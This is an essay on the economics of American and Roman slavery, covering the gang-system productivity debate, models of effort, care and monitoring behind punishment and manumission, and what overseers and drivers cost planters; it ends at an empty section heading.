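In articles published in 1977 and 1980, Fogel and Engerman denied that 1859 had been an exceptional year for cotton and said that their main findings would hold even if cotton had done much worse. They estimated that 41 per cent of the growth in cotton output during the 1850s came from newly improved land, 42 per cent from switching land out of other crops, and 8 per cent from the westward shift of cotton growing. That left only 9 per cent for everything else, including a lucky harvest.

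Olmstead and Rhode (2010), in *Productivity Growth and the Regional Dynamics of Antebellum Southern Development*, checked this against 423 cotton counties whose boundaries had not changed. They found that cotton output tended to grow faster where corn output also grew faster, the reverse of what we would expect if planters had mainly switched land from corn to cotton. Cotton output also rose much less than one for one with improved land, and changes in corn output and improved land together explained only 37 per cent of the variation in cotton growth among counties. These results undermine the calculation that Fogel and Engerman used to show that 1859 was not a freak year, though they do not prove that it was one.

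Olmstead and Rhode attribute much of the South's growth to better cotton plants. In 1806 a Mississippi planter, Walter Burling, brought seeds home from Mexico City, and his neighbours spent decades crossing and selecting from them. The new varieties yielded more, resisted pests better and were much easier to pick. Most of the breeding took place on large plantations in the south-west, and the varieties grew best in the soils and climates where planters had bred them. By 1861 the average picker gathered 126 pounds a day in the newer states, compared with 83 in the older ones.

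A large plantation with rich soil and the latest seed would therefore have scored well on the index whether or not its owner used gangs. The figures by farm size fit this explanation. Among farms with no enslaved workers, those in the newer states scored about 15 per cent higher than those in the older ones, but among plantations with 16 to 50 enslaved workers the gap was 41 per cent. Gangs might have worked better in the west, but it is at least as likely that the owners of the larger plantations there had bought the best cotton land.

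### Where the gangs worked

The census recorded so little about work that arguments about the index may never be settled. Plantation diaries offer a more direct test. If hoe and plough gangs hurried each other along, they must have worked fairly close together, and some planters recorded where each gang was.

One of them was Francis Terry Leak, of Tippah County, Mississippi, whose records Metzer and many later writers used as evidence for coordinated gangs. Olmstead and Rhode went through his entries from 24 May to 25 July 1853, when the season's cultivation ended. They could locate both gangs on 40 days. On 26 of those days (65 per cent), the gangs had no fields in common. On the other days, the overlap was usually slight. On 24 May the hoe gang worked in three fields and the plough gang in five, with only one field in common. On 1 June each gang worked in fields that the other did not visit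 for about a week.

Leak also seems to have set tasks for individual workers with hoes and ploughs. Eli Capell of Amite County, Mississippi, another planter on whose records Metzer relied heavily, almost always used the task system, according to Olmstead and Rhode. His plantation was hundreds of miles from the rice coast, so the coast's custom of setting tasks does not obviously explain his choice. At least one of the plantations used as a standard example of gang efficiency therefore relied mostly on task labour.

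The planting procession has a similar problem. *Time on the Cross* has no footnotes, but Olmstead and Rhode think its description may come from a letter that a South Carolina planter published in 1850 under the name "Colo". His workers had done the heavy ploughing weeks before. For the planting, he used sets of four people and required each set to plant ten acres a day, which looks more like task labour than gang labour. A farm with only four workers could have organised the job the same way. Olmstead and Rhode add that on most plantations many of the same people ploughed, harrowed and later planted, with days or weeks between operations.

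The test covers only one plantation for two months, and it appears in a preliminary draft. Olmstead and Rhode (2014) dropped the count of days from their revised version but kept the conclusion that cotton plantations had nothing approaching an assembly line. A defender of Fogel could also say that the gangs did not need to meet, because a hoe gang that knew when the ploughs were due still had a deadline. But a gap of a week leaves little of the constant pressure that Fogel and Engerman described, and no driver could have gone back and forth between gangs in distant fields.

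The test also doesn't rule out pressure inside a single gang. Olmsted described a hoe gang of nearly two hundred people who moved in lines with a driver behind them, regardless of what the ploughs were doing. Fogel and Engerman cited this scene as a remarkable display of teamwork. Sutch objects that Olmsted meant it to show how much the work depended on the threat of whipping. The workers came from two plantations, so they may not have worked together often, and what Olmsted saw was more like obedience than practised coordination.

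Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a gang. Sutch finds only scattered evidence of the gang system in the last decades of slavery, and Wright thinks it was going out of use by 1840. Both mean the interlocking teams that Fogel and Engerman described. Olmstead and Rhode agree that the plantation records clearly show people working in groups. They allow that gangs may have made it easier to supervise and speed up the work, but doubt that this gave planters a true productivity advantage.

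### A 70 per cent advantage in half a year

Olmstead and Rhode also ask how much of the year gangs could have affected. Picking took several months of intensive work and was not done in gangs. Planters could weigh each person's cotton, so they did not need everyone to move in line. There was little gang work in winter either. A generous estimate is that gangs operated for six months of the year.

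Let a free farmer produce one unit a month, or 12 a year. A worker who is 70 per cent more productive produces 20.4. If that worker has no advantage in the six months without gangs, those months yield 6 units and the other six must yield 14.4. That is 2.4 units a month, or 140 per cent more than the free farmer. In general:

advantage needed during gang work = annual advantage ÷ share of the year spent in gangs

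Olmstead and Rhode think closely linked gangs may have operated for only a few weeks a year, if at all. If they operated for four weeks, a gang worker would have needed to produce about ten times as much as a free farmer during that time.

The sum assumes that output accumulated evenly from month to month, but hoeing yields nothing to sell until someone picks the cotton. Correcting for this weakens the case for gangs further. Most writers agree that picking limited how much cotton a plantation could produce. If so, faster hoeing in June would have added little to the crop, because the same people could not have picked any more in October. An advantage as large as the one Fogel claimed would have had to appear in the picking, where people did not work as a gang.

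Fogel died in June 2013, five months before the draft was dated, so he never responded to the day count or this calculation. His last general reply was *The Slavery Debates*, which maintained that the main findings of *Time on the Cross* still held. Olmstead and Rhode thank Engerman for commenting on the 2014 version but do not report what he said.

### When landowners had to pay for gang labour

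Emancipation ended owners' power to force people into gangs but left the land, the crops and most of the workers the same. Fogel attributed most of the fall in Southern agricultural productivity after the war to the break-up of the gangs. If gangs were as productive as he believed, landowners and freed people had good reason to keep them and share the extra output.

Landowners did try to keep the gangs. According to Parman, they had to pay free workers a premium of about $75 a year for gang labour, while the gain in efficiency was worth only about $23. No employer could afford that for long. Slaveholders, however, had got the gain without paying the premium, and the enslaved workers bore the hardship without compensation. On the Mississippi estate that Olmsted described, overseers cost less than $10 a hand, so a gain of $23 would have made close supervision profitable.

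Fenoaltea drew a stronger conclusion. He reasoned that if large groups were more productive because of their size, employers would have rebuilt them with free workers. Instead the gangs broke up, so he attributed their productivity specifically to "their subjection to the lash". His argument explains why the system disappeared, but not how much it had produced. The $75 may also reflect more than the strain of the work, since someone who had spent years under a driver had reasons to refuse another one, even for shorter hours.

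In *One Kind of Freedom* (1977), Roger Ransom and Sutch estimated that the rural black population also worked 28 to 37 per cent fewer hours per head after emancipation. Many women and children did less field work, and people took more days off. If the labour exponent was 0.6 and land and capital did not change, shorter hours alone would have cut output per head by 18 to 24 per cent. Much of the fall in output could therefore have happened even if people produced as much per hour as before.

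Fogel held that gang workers put in fewer hours than free farmers but made up for it by working more intensely. Olmstead and Rhode examined about 800 narratives and oral histories of slavery. Roughly a quarter gave both the start and the end of the working day, and nine in ten of those described a day that ran roughly from sunrise to sunset. Northern farmers also worked long summer days, so the narratives do not show who worked more over a whole year. Even if enslaved people worked fewer hours than Northern farmers, they could still have worked far more than they chose to once they were free.

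Slaveholders also used force to decide who worked and where. Hilt describes a view, which he associates with Wright and others, that slavery's advantage lay in property rights over labour rather than in gang organisation. An owner could buy workers and compel them to move to fertile land where there was nobody to hire. At harvest he could send everyone into the fields, including people who normally worked in the house or at a trade. *American slavery and labour market power* (Naidu 2020) treats violence to prevent people from quitting as the defining feature of coerced labour. *The Economic Geography of American Slavery* (Allen, Chen and Naidu 2025) presents a model in which slaveholders make people work more and assign them to whatever work earns the owner most.

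This view fits the evidence better than the assembly-line explanation does. It accounts for high output on good western land and for the large picking force, and it does not require hoe and plough gangs to have worked in the same field. The driver's constant watch may have raised output in the months of hoeing, but nobody has separated its effect from that of longer hours. The claim that coordination between gangs raised output has the least evidence.

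The higher output was also inefficient if the costs to the workers are counted. *One Giant Leap*, a study of emancipation's effect on the national economy, adds the costs that slavery imposed on enslaved people to the ordinary costs of production. Output fell after emancipation, but total costs fell much further, and the net gain was equivalent to a 4 to 35 per cent rise in American productivity. Chicago Booth reports that the researchers began with what employers paid freed people to continue gang labour. The range is wide because there is no agreed way to price what people suffered.

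### Sharecropping and the return of tasks

In most of the cotton South, sharecropping replaced the gangs within a few years of emancipation. Each family farmed its own plot and gave the landowner a share of the crop, often half. This greatly reduced the need for a driver, because a family that neglected the work lost income. Landowners could largely check the harvest instead of watching the work, though many continued to visit the fields and give orders.

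On the rice coast, freed people returned to something like the old task system. Bell's *Freedmen's Labor in Coastal South Carolina* describes the contracts that landowners and the army first pressed on them. Workers received food until the harvest and then a third to a half of the crop. In return, they had to do whatever the planter directed, behave respectfully and keep visitors off the property. Women began signing on as half or three-quarter hands, using the planters' own ratings to keep more of their time.

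After the first year many people refused to sign contracts at all. The two-day system of exchanging labour for land, or a three-day version, replaced the contracts and dominated lowcountry farming through the 1880s. Like a task, it limited what the landowner could demand and left the rest of the time to the worker.

Rice output nevertheless collapsed in South Carolina, from about 119 million pounds in 1859 to about 32 million in 1869, according to the federal census. The war had wrecked fields and buildings, and nobody can say how much of the fall came from shorter hours. But the end of the gang system cannot explain the fall, because rice planters had used the task system for more than a century.

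## Work that needs effort and work that needs care

Fenoaltea credited the gangs' productivity to the lash, but he did not expect the lash to work for every job. In his 1984 model, an owner wanted both effort and care from a worker. Effort is physical exertion, and care is attention, judgement and some willingness to do the job well. Every job takes both, but hauling ore takes mostly effort and pruning a vine mostly care.

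An owner could use pain and close supervision to make people work, or he could offer rewards such as money or the prospect of freedom. Pain suits work that needs effort, because a driver can see who has stopped digging and a frightened person can still dig. It is poorly suited to work that needs care, because fear makes people careless and resentment gives them a reason to do damage. The owner gives something up each time he grants a reward, but someone who wants the reward needs less watching.

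Fenoaltea based his claim about fear on psychological research into stress. He quoted the economist Tibor Scitovsky, who wrote that at most a quarter of soldiers under attack manage to fire their rifles, a figure that historians have since disputed. An example closer to ordinary work comes from an American arsenal at Watertown, where managers introduced "scientific management" in the years before the First World War. The workers there were free and were not whipped, but the foreman of the machine shop complained that the more often men were punished for mistakes, the more "terror-stricken" they became about reading the drawings correctly.

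### Effort and care as two inputs

An isoquant is a curve joining all the combinations of two inputs that give the same output. Fenoaltea puts effort on the horizontal axis and care on the vertical one, so the slope shows how much extra care would make up for a small loss of effort. The curve is steep for hauling ore, where care is a poor substitute for effort, and shallow for pruning, where a little more care makes up for a large loss of effort.

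A simple formula illustrates what this means for an owner:

output = Eᵃ × C¹⁻ᵃ

E is effort, C is care and *a* is the weight on effort. When a job uses equal amounts of both, the slope is *a* ÷ (1 − *a*), which is 4 if *a* is 0.8 and a quarter if *a* is 0.2. Suppose a driver with a whip raises effort by 30 per cent and lowers care by 30 per cent. Output then rises by about 15 per cent if *a* is 0.8 and falls by about 21 per cent if *a* is 0.2. With these invented numbers, the whip raises output only if *a* is above about 0.58. The owner must also pay the driver, though he saves the reward he would otherwise have given.

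### What a careless worker could ruin

The curve also depends on what people work with, since carelessness does more damage among expensive things that break easily. Fenoaltea therefore estimated how much property in the American South needed careful handling in 1860. He started from Ransom and Sutch's figure of about $600 of land, buildings, animals and equipment per enslaved person, and counted only the parts that someone could easily damage:

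| Assets that needed care | Share of the total | Value per person |
|---|---|---|
| Livestock and equipment | 18% | $108 |
| Buildings (17% of the 82% held in land and buildings) | 14% | $84 |
| Vulnerable improvements to the land | 4% | $23 |
| Total | 36% | $215 |

The third figure is small because most improvements were hard to undo. They made up about 56 per cent of the value of the land without its buildings, but nine-tenths of that was the original clearing and ditching. Fenoaltea rounds the total to $200, a quarter of the price of an average enslaved person and an eighth of that of a prime field hand. Because the workers could do so little damage, an owner could drive them hard and put up with their carelessness and anger.

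A Roman vineyard owner had more to lose. Establishing a *iugerum* of vines, about five-eighths of an acre, cost some 2,000 sesterces, about the price of an ordinary enslaved labourer. One labourer could tend five *iugera*, so he worked among vines that had cost five times his own price. Even if each labourer had four dependants, the vines cost about one labourer's price per enslaved person on the estate. That ratio is roughly eight times the American one for a prime hand.

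Columella, a Roman writer on farming, gave advice that fits these figures. He wanted an overseer who could manage men without cruelty, and he advised keeping people in the infirmary even if they were only pretending to be ill. Fenoaltea suggests that owners might have profited from hiring outside gangs for heavy digging, because driving their own workers would have lost them those workers' goodwill. But Columella also argued against farming with chain gangs, so some landowners probably used them.

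The American estimate leaves out the growing crop, which was easy to ruin with a hoe. It is also an average, and an angry worker could probably do more harm to the banks and ditches of a rice plantation than to a cleared cotton field.

### Mines, workshops and households

Mining is the clearest example of work suited to force in Fenoaltea's model. Diodorus and Strabo recorded the hardships of enslaved miners in the ancient world. At Potosí, a silver mine in what is now Bolivia, unfree workers carried and ground the ore in the late colonial period, while the skilled men who cut it from the seam were all free.

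The Chocó region of Colombia looks like an exception, because owners there freed many enslaved miners. Fenoaltea answers that these miners recovered precious metal from loose deposits, which required care more than strength. That is plausible, but he classified the work this way when he needed to explain an awkward case. People who handled gold all day may also have had better chances than other miners to save up for their freedom.

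Even rowing a galley, which looks like pure exertion, took skill when the oars were arranged in the most effective way. Without a separate measure of effort and care, it is easy to classify a job to fit how owners treated the people doing it.

We would expect workshops to have relied on rewards, and many did. Ironworks in Maryland and Virginia seem to have preferred incentive payments to the whip, while the mines did not. The same contrast appears between two attempts to manage people without violence. Robert Owen banned the beating of children in his British mills and still made high profits. A missionary society tried to turn its Codrington sugar plantations in Barbados into model estates held together by affection, but failed, and in 1827 drivers there were still whipping women in the fields.

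Household service was unpleasant work that free people avoided when they could, but it also required trust. Owners therefore kept enslaved servants but rewarded loyal ones, sometimes with freedom. Servants had few chances to earn money, so Fenoaltea presumes that owners usually freed them without asking them to pay. Owners often required freed servants to keep serving, but freedom was still worth having because it ended the punishments that only unfree people faced.

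### Why some owners sold people their freedom

Barzel (1977), in *An Economic Analysis of Slavery*, used the cost of what he called policing to explain why an owner might pay or free an enslaved worker, even though doing so seems to defeat the owner's purpose. A free person gives up some income for rest and more pleasant work. An owner gains nothing from either, so if policing cost nothing, he would take everything an enslaved person could produce beyond the food and shelter needed to keep working. Because policing is expensive, he tolerates some idleness and sometimes offers payment instead.

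Some skilled enslaved people bought their freedom at full value within a decade. This would have taken a whole working life if their owners could already extract everything they were able to produce. Barzel infers that these people were expensive to supervise, and that they produced more when working for themselves than their owners could force out of them.

He takes an example from Olmsted. The executor of an estate had charge of an enslaved man who should have earned $150 a year. In one year the man's wages came to $18, and his medical care cost $45. The executor finally offered him his freedom for about $400. The man soon paid it with money from extra work in a tobacco factory and some help from a free brother.

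In the early 1960s the economist John Moes discussed self-purchase as a way for owners to profit. Ronald Findlay built a formal model of incentives and manumission (the freeing of enslaved people) in 1975, and Fenoaltea credits it with raising many of the issues in his own paper. If self-purchase benefited both owners and enslaved people, though, cotton planters should have used it too. Moes cited two who did, an unnamed Mississippi planter and John McDonogh, but Fenoaltea traced the unnamed planter and found that he was almost certainly McDonogh.

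McDonogh owned a brickyard and a construction and property business rather than a cotton plantation, which left Moes with no plantation cases. The people McDonogh enslaved were skilled builders. He once turned down $5,000 for a man he was letting buy his own freedom for $600, which looks more like philanthropy than profit-seeking.

Fenoaltea argues that planters freed so few people because field work was effort-intensive, which made driving people more profitable than rewarding them. In Barzel's account, owners refused to sell people their freedom because an owner known to accept offers gave everyone a motive to work badly and bring the price down, as an archdeacon in Barbados warned. Southern opinion, and often state law, also discouraged manumission, partly because a large free black population would have made escape easier. These other reasons could explain why manumission was rare even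 if some field work needed care.

Barzel admitted that he could not predict which enslaved people would buy their freedom. Fenoaltea's model predicts that they should mainly be those whose work needed care.

### When an owner cannot tell who worked hard

Dari-Mattiacci, in *Slavery and Freedom*, accepts much of this pattern but explains it by what the owner knows, not by how fear affects the worker. An owner sees only signs of effort, which are reliable in simple work, where anyone can see whether a trench is finished, but unreliable in complex work. If a trading voyage loses money, the owner may not know whether the man in charge was idle or prices fell.

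An owner spends little on punishment when he can reliably tell how hard people worked. If the threat works, he rarely has to carry it out, whereas he must give a reward whenever people do what he wants. When he can't reliably tell, the threat has to be larger to have the same effect, and he more often punishes people who worked hard.

Some simplified arithmetic shows the size of the change. Let the burden of working hard, as the worker feels it, be 1. A punishment or reward must make working hard better than idling by at least that much:

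| | Reliable signs | Poor signs |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that an idle worker looks idle | 95% | 60% |
| Chance that a hard worker looks idle | 5% | 40% |
| Smallest punishment or reward that works | 1.1 | 5 |
| Average punishment of a hard worker | 0.06 | 2 |
| Average reward to a hard worker | 1.06 | 3 |

Punishment also costs the owner, because beatings injure people he has bought and perhaps trained. When the signs are reliable, rewards become cheaper only if a unit of punishment costs him 19 times as much as a unit of reward, but one and a half times is enough when the signs are poor.

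Dari-Mattiacci therefore expects rewards where signs are poor and the owner has invested a lot in the worker or in the business the worker runs. He also expects larger rewards for more complex work, which Fenoaltea's model does not explain. Some Roman freedmen became richer than senators. Because an owner may use both methods, this version also allows for punishment in careful work.

The two explanations differ most over careful work that is easy to check. A badly made barrel leaks, so an owner can tell a good cooper (barrel maker) from a bad one. If fear spoils careful work, the owner should still reward the cooper, but if what matters is the owner's information, a threat may be enough. Dari-Mattiacci concludes that the limit on punishment depends on the owner's means of monitoring. This argument applies more easily to AI agents than one about fear.

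### Manumission in Rome and the Americas

Both models predict that owners would free more people in complex, careful work, and the broad pattern fits. In the 1850s American owners freed about 0.06 per cent of enslaved people a year. Fenoaltea cites an estimate of 16,000 people freed a year in Rome between 81 and 49 BC, when there were 3 to 4 million enslaved people. That is 0.4 to 0.5 per cent a year, seven to nine times the American rate.

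The Roman figure comes from what may have been the yield of a tax on manumissions, and Fenoaltea concedes that such calculations are probably worthless. He relies more on signs that Romans expected slaves to be freed. Cicero referred to six years as the normal term of captivity. An inscription at Ostia, Rome's port, lists the town's freedmen with two names and its slaves with one, followed by a blank space for the name they would gain when freed. Temin (2001), in *The Labor Supply of the Early Roman Empire*, similarly argues that frequent manumission gave enslaved Romans a reason to cooperate that enslaved people in the Americas lacked.

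Comparisons within a society are better evidence because the people compared live under the same laws. The sociologist Orlando Patterson found that manumission was more common in towns in Latin America, the Caribbean, Greece, Rome and Han China. In the West Indies, house servants and tradesmen were freed more often than field workers. But the historian Barzel cites for this attributes it to their closer contact with owners and better chances of earning cash. Jobs that need care, and jobs about which owners have poor information, also tend to offer that contact and cash, so we can't tell from the pattern which of these factors mattered.

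In a group of people freed from slavery in Athens and recorded between 349 and 329 BC, only 12 of 79 men and none of 56 women had worked in agriculture. The group does not represent everyone enslaved in Athens, because owners freed some kinds of workers much more readily than others, a problem Fenoaltea warns about in such lists. The models predict this selection, but measuring it would require knowing how many people in each occupation stayed enslaved.

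Dari-Mattiacci uses the same reasoning to explain change over time. From the third century BC, Roman armies conquered rich, highly urbanised regions and brought back educated captives, just as expanding trade increased the demand for people to manage it. Later conquests supplied fewer skilled captives, and by the third century AD trade had shrunk. Owners then had fewer complex tasks to delegate and less reason to offer rewards.

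This account fits what he reports about the Roman economy, but slavery depended on more than incentives. Scheidel (2005) also lists a society's values among the variables that decided whether large-scale slavery succeeded. According to *The comparative economics of slavery in the Greco-Roman world* (2009), economies in which slavery reached every sector were rare. Heavy, simple work was common, so the type of work alone cannot explain where such economies arose.

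The supply of labour also mattered. Scheidel's *Real Slave Prices and the Relative Cost of Slave Labor* finds that, relative to wages and grain, enslaved people were cheap in classical Athens and expensive in Roman Egypt. A low-skilled enslaved person in Athens cost only about 150 days of an unskilled worker's wages, according to Observatorio Económico's *La economía de la esclavitud grecorromana*. Athenian owners still freed people in crafts and trade, although Dari-Mattiacci's argument implies that such low prices should have made owners readier to punish, since they had less to lose. Training may have made the people they freed much more valuable than unskilled enslaved workers.

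The risk of escape is another reason to offer rewards. Cicero's enslaved librarian, Dionysius, ran away to Dalmatia, told people there that he was free, and was still at large two years later. An educated man could pass as free more easily than a field worker. *Choice of slavery institutions in Ancient Greece* (2023) models Athens and Sparta using the risks of flight and revolt, the cost of guarding people, and the distinction between effort and care. Rewards that seem intended to encourage careful work may have been partly intended to keep people from leaving.

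### Rice and tobacco

Rice work was exhausting and fairly simple, so Fenoaltea's model seems to predict gangs under close watch, yet lowcountry planters set tasks. The model treats pain and close supervision as a single method, but on a rice plantation a driver could punish someone for leaving an assigned square unfinished without having watched that person all day.

Barzel explains that this was possible because an owner can check output after the job is done, but has to police effort continuously. If he can measure output, the threat of punishment works even when nobody is standing by with a whip. Otherwise he has to watch effort, and work stops as soon as he looks away. Olmsted described an overseer who rode along a line of workers, and whenever he reached one end, those at the other end stopped until he turned back.

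So the model needs a second variable, the cost of measuring output, which also separates rice from sugar. Dari-Mattiacci's version comes closer, because a marked square reliably shows how much effort someone made. But it does not explain why enslaved people had free time after finishing their tasks. If threats worked so well at so little expense, the planter could have set bigger tasks and kept people in the field until dark.

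Barzel argues that a customary quota stopped people from hiding their strength. If an owner set each person's task by ability, everyone would have a reason to seem weak. A standard task removes that reason, but the owner must then let strong workers leave early. Barzel suggests that some weaker workers died of exhaustion trying to keep up. The rice planters' ratings of hands made some allowance for differences in strength, so the standard was uniform only within each class. Barzel's explanation leaves out the workers' bargaining power, which Chaplin found was greatest when the fields needed weeding.

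Tobacco is a more serious problem for Fenoaltea's model. It was the most delicate of the main plantation crops, so the model predicts that growers would have relied on rewards and supervised less. Instead they kept small gangs under close supervision, as Morgan's explanation of the task system predicts.

Both could be right if Southern planters had few strong rewards to offer. A Roman owner could promise freedom after some years of good service, and people believed the promise because they saw others freed. A Virginia planter who made the same promise would have gone against local opinion and the interests of other slaveholders. He could still pay small sums or grant privileges, but for a job like picking worms off tobacco leaves, he mostly sent someone to watch the workers.

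## What overseers and drivers cost, and who watched them

A planter who hired an overseer had to pay him and check whether he was doing his job. On a large plantation, the pay was small compared with the value of the crop. Checking on him was harder, because an overseer could hide as much from an absent owner as a field hand could hide from the overseer.

### How many plantations had an overseer

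The 1850 census counted 18,859 overseers in the United States. In *The Overseer* (1966), the historian William Scarborough assumed that every planter with more than fifty enslaved people employed at least one overseer. On that assumption, the remaining overseers were enough for only 11 per cent of the 84,328 planters who owned between ten and fifty people.

Fogel and Engerman started from the smaller farms and got a very different result. In their sample, 14.5 per cent of plantations with 16 to 50 enslaved people had a free overseer, as did 3 per cent of farms with 15 or fewer. At those rates, small and medium-sized farms would have employed 13,739 of the overseers in the 1850 census. Another 1,887 worked in the North, where "overseer" could mean a supervisor in a factory or on a free farm. That leaves 3,233 for the largest plantations, enough for at most 40 per cent of them.

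The 40 per cent was calculated by subtraction, so any error in the other figures affects it. If the true number on the smaller farms was a tenth lower, the share of large plantations with an overseer could be as high as 57 per cent. The sample also comes from the 1860 census, not the 1850 one. Scarborough's estimate has the opposite weakness, because it assumes that all the large plantations had overseers. Olmstead and Rhode are closer to Scarborough, and say that the business historian Alfred Chandler was wrong to claim that planters did not commonly employ white overseers. Overseers seem to have been rare on small farms and common on large ones, but nobody has established how common they were.

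Plantation size varied by crop, and the demand for overseers probably varied with it. Using the 1860 census, the agricultural historian Lewis Gray found that half of all enslaved people in the South lived on holdings with at least 23 enslaved people. The figure was 64 in the rice and sea island cotton region of South Carolina and Georgia, and 81 in the sugar region of Louisiana. Cotton planters ran both small farms and huge estates. In Issaquena County, Mississippi, a cotton county on the river, the figure was 118.

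### What an overseer earned

*A Very Serious Business* (Schantz, 1987) is a study of the Ball family's rice plantations near Charleston that compares their overseers with others. Most of the figures below come from it, and the last comes from Olmsted's account of the Mississippi estate.

| Place and period | Main crop | Overseer's yearly pay |
|---|---|---|
| Ball plantations, South Carolina, 1813–1825 | Rice | $220 to $600 |
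| South Carolina and Louisiana, 1820s, fewer than 100 enslaved people | Rice and sugar | $500 to $700 |
| Gowrie, Georgia, 1833–1839 | Rice | $300 to $500 |
| Georgia coast, 1844–1853 | Mixed | $283 on average |
| Mississippi estate, 1850s, over 100 hands | Cotton | $500 to $1,000 |

Scarborough found that managers of large rice and sugar estates earned the highest salaries. The table does not isolate the effect of the crop, because the years and plantation sizes also differ. Managers of several hundred people could earn more than any of the men in the table. In an 1863 memoir excerpted in Spartacus Educational's *Slave Overseers*, Francis Fredric, who had spent fifty years in slavery, put these managers' pay at $1,200 to $1,400.

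Besides a salary, the Balls' contracts gave the overseer feed for his horses, the right to keep livestock, a share of the plantation's food, and an enslaved woman to cook for him. The owner sometimes got two supervisors for one salary. CRC Press, which publishes Laura Sandy's *The Overseers of Early American Slavery* (2020), notes that overseers and their wives often formed "supervisory partnerships". Counts of overseers therefore leave out some of the people who supervised.

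### The cost per hand

Hugh McCauley managed a rice plantation on the Pee Dee River for Isaac Ball, who looked after it for a relative, John Moultrie. McCauley earned $600 a year, and 119 enslaved people lived there:

$600 ÷ 119 = $5.04 per enslaved person

Some of the 119 were children or too old for field work. By the conventional rule of one full hand for every two enslaved people, the plantation had about sixty full hands, so McCauley cost about $10 per hand.

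The closest figures for a hand's yearly output come from Edisto Island, where cotton planters averaged $170 to $260 per hand in 1808. By those figures, McCauley's salary per hand was 4 to 6 per cent of what a hand produced in a year. If the woman who cooked for the overseer would otherwise have been a full field hand, her lost field work cost another $3 to $4 per hand.

The result is similar for cotton fifty years later. Olmstead and Rhode's regressions imply that a typical cotton plantation with fifty or more enslaved people produced about $181 per worker in 1860, or $247 if women and children are counted as fractions of a man. They think their method understates livestock production. An overseer on Olmsted's Mississippi estate cost less than $10 a hand, which at these figures is no more than about 4 to 5.5 per cent of output, so he paid for himself if he raised output by more than that.

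Overseers cost small planters much more per hand. A farm with sixteen enslaved people had about eight full hands. Even at the Georgia coast's average of $283, an overseer would have cost $35 per hand, or 14 per cent of $247. That expense largely explains why so few small slaveholders hired an overseer when they or their sons could watch eight people themselves.

### Drivers

An overseer with sixty or a hundred hands in several fields could not watch them all, so he relied on drivers. *Overseers and Drivers*, an encyclopedia article, describes the typical driver as an older man with a reputation for obedience and diligence, who sometimes replaced the overseer on smaller farms.

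A driver drew no overseer's salary, but the owner lost the value of the field work he would otherwise have done. At the 1860 values for cotton, that was perhaps $180 to $250 a year if he did no field work, which is less than most of the salaries in the table. Suppose a planter has 120 hands in three fields. Three overseers at $500 each would cost him $12.50 a hand. One overseer and three drivers, each giving up $200 of field work, would cost about $9 a hand, and three drivers with no overseer would cost $5.

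Some planters did without an overseer. *Known To Be Equal to the Management* (Sandy and Phillips, 2021) traces enslaved men who ran plantations in eighteenth-century Virginia and South Carolina, often illegally. From 1712 South Carolina fined owners who kept six or more enslaved people at work on a plantation where no white person lived. Yet according to a 1794 letter in a rice planter's papers, the best crops per hand came from places with "no overseer, but only a Black Driver".

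George Washington used at least seven enslaved overseers between 1766 and his death in 1799. Just before the Revolution, he paid them about a tenth of what he paid a free overseer and gave them better food and housing. He wrote that one of them, Davy Gray, did the job as well as the white overseers and "with more quietness than any of them". Landon Carter, another Virginia planter, turned to enslaved managers after an experienced Scottish farmer failed to get the work he wanted from the people on his plantation and asked for wages Carter could not afford.

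A manager on low wages could still cost the owner a lot. In 1764 the South Carolina planter Henry Laurens bought Samuel Massey, who could read and write and knew construction, for about four times the price of a prime field hand, so he paid for Massey's ability in the purchase price instead of a salary.

### Divided loyalties

American Heritage's *The Black Slave Driver* describes privileged enslaved workers, including drivers, as "the most dangerous of slaves" but also the most necessary. They knew what the owner needed and where he was vulnerable. They also lived among the people they supervised, who could make their lives easier or harder.

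McCauley ran into this as soon as he arrived on the Pee Dee in 1814. He complained to Ball that the driver, Jacob, "carrys no authority" and could get people to do only what they liked. Jacob may have been weak, or may have been protecting the others from a new overseer, and McCauley could not easily have told which. McCauley wanted to replace Jacob with a man called Old Tarter. Four months later, Old Tarter said his hand was lame. McCauley found no injury and told the driver to flog him if he did not work, so Tarter ran away for nearly two months.

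Fredric wrote that some masters made an enslaved man the overseer to save a salary and get as much work as possible out of everyone else, and threatened to flog him if he was not cruel enough. A driver under that threat might abuse people simply to protect himself, so the owner could learn little from his harshness about whether the work needed it.

An enslaved manager could get results without driving people harder. Edmund Bagge, a Virginia planter, recorded good crops in 1731 and 1732 under an enslaved overseer called Cromwell, who let people work "at a pace more of their own choosing". White overseers had failed to get bigger crops from the same people. Two years of one planter's accounts are thin evidence, but they suggest that an overseer the workers trusted could be worth more to the owner than a severe one.

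That trust could also work against the owner. In 1781 a British warship anchored off Mount Vernon, and seventeen people escaped to it, led by an enslaved overseer named Frederick. Washington then began to pay regular salaries to some of the enslaved overseers who had stayed. Sandy and Phillips think the two events were probably connected, and conclude that these men had learned they could be paid for their loyalty.

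### Judging overseers by the crop

An owner who lived elsewhere could learn the size of the crop more easily than how the overseer had produced it. But a poor crop could result from bad luck or bad management, and its size did not show which, as with the failed trading voyage in Dari-Mattiacci's model. Sandy and Phillips (2021) find in *Reputation and 'Reputational Entrepreneurship' in the Colonial South and Early Republic* that planters made overseers scapegoats for poor crops.

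A good crop could mislead an owner too, because an overseer could get one by exhausting the workers or the soil. Some planters paid overseers a share of the crop, which gave them more reason to do this. Suppose an overseer on a one-tenth share drives people so hard that the crop is worth $1,000 more, but the damage to their health and to the land costs the owner $1,500. The overseer gains $100. The owner gets the other $900 but ends up $600 worse off, and the workers whose health was damaged lose the most.

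A fixed salary reduced this temptation but did not remove it, since an overseer with a record of big crops could find another job. William Gambell produced large, profitable crops for Laurens, but in 1773 Laurens objected to his brutality. Gambell resigned and easily found a similar post. His next employer evidently either cared more about the crops or did not know about the brutality.

Short tenures made the problem worse, because an overseer who expected to leave within a few years would not be there when the fields gave out. Scarborough found that overseers on the South Carolina coast stayed with an employer for a little over three and a half years on average, and that turnover was a bigger problem in the newer cotton states. Many owners judged overseers using printed account books, which had pages for the cotton each person picked but none for the condition of the fields.

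Overseers were probably not the main cause of worn-out land, though. Fogel and Engerman estimated that yields in the older states fell by about 5 per cent for every decade of settlement, or about six cents an acre each year. Fertilising an acre with guano cost between $2 and $5. At 10 per cent interest, preventing a yearly loss of six cents is worth about 60 cents, far less than the guano cost. If these estimates are roughly right, an owner who managed his own fields would also have let them decline. No similar calculation exists for the damage to the workers' health, which mattered far more.

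### What planters said about overseers

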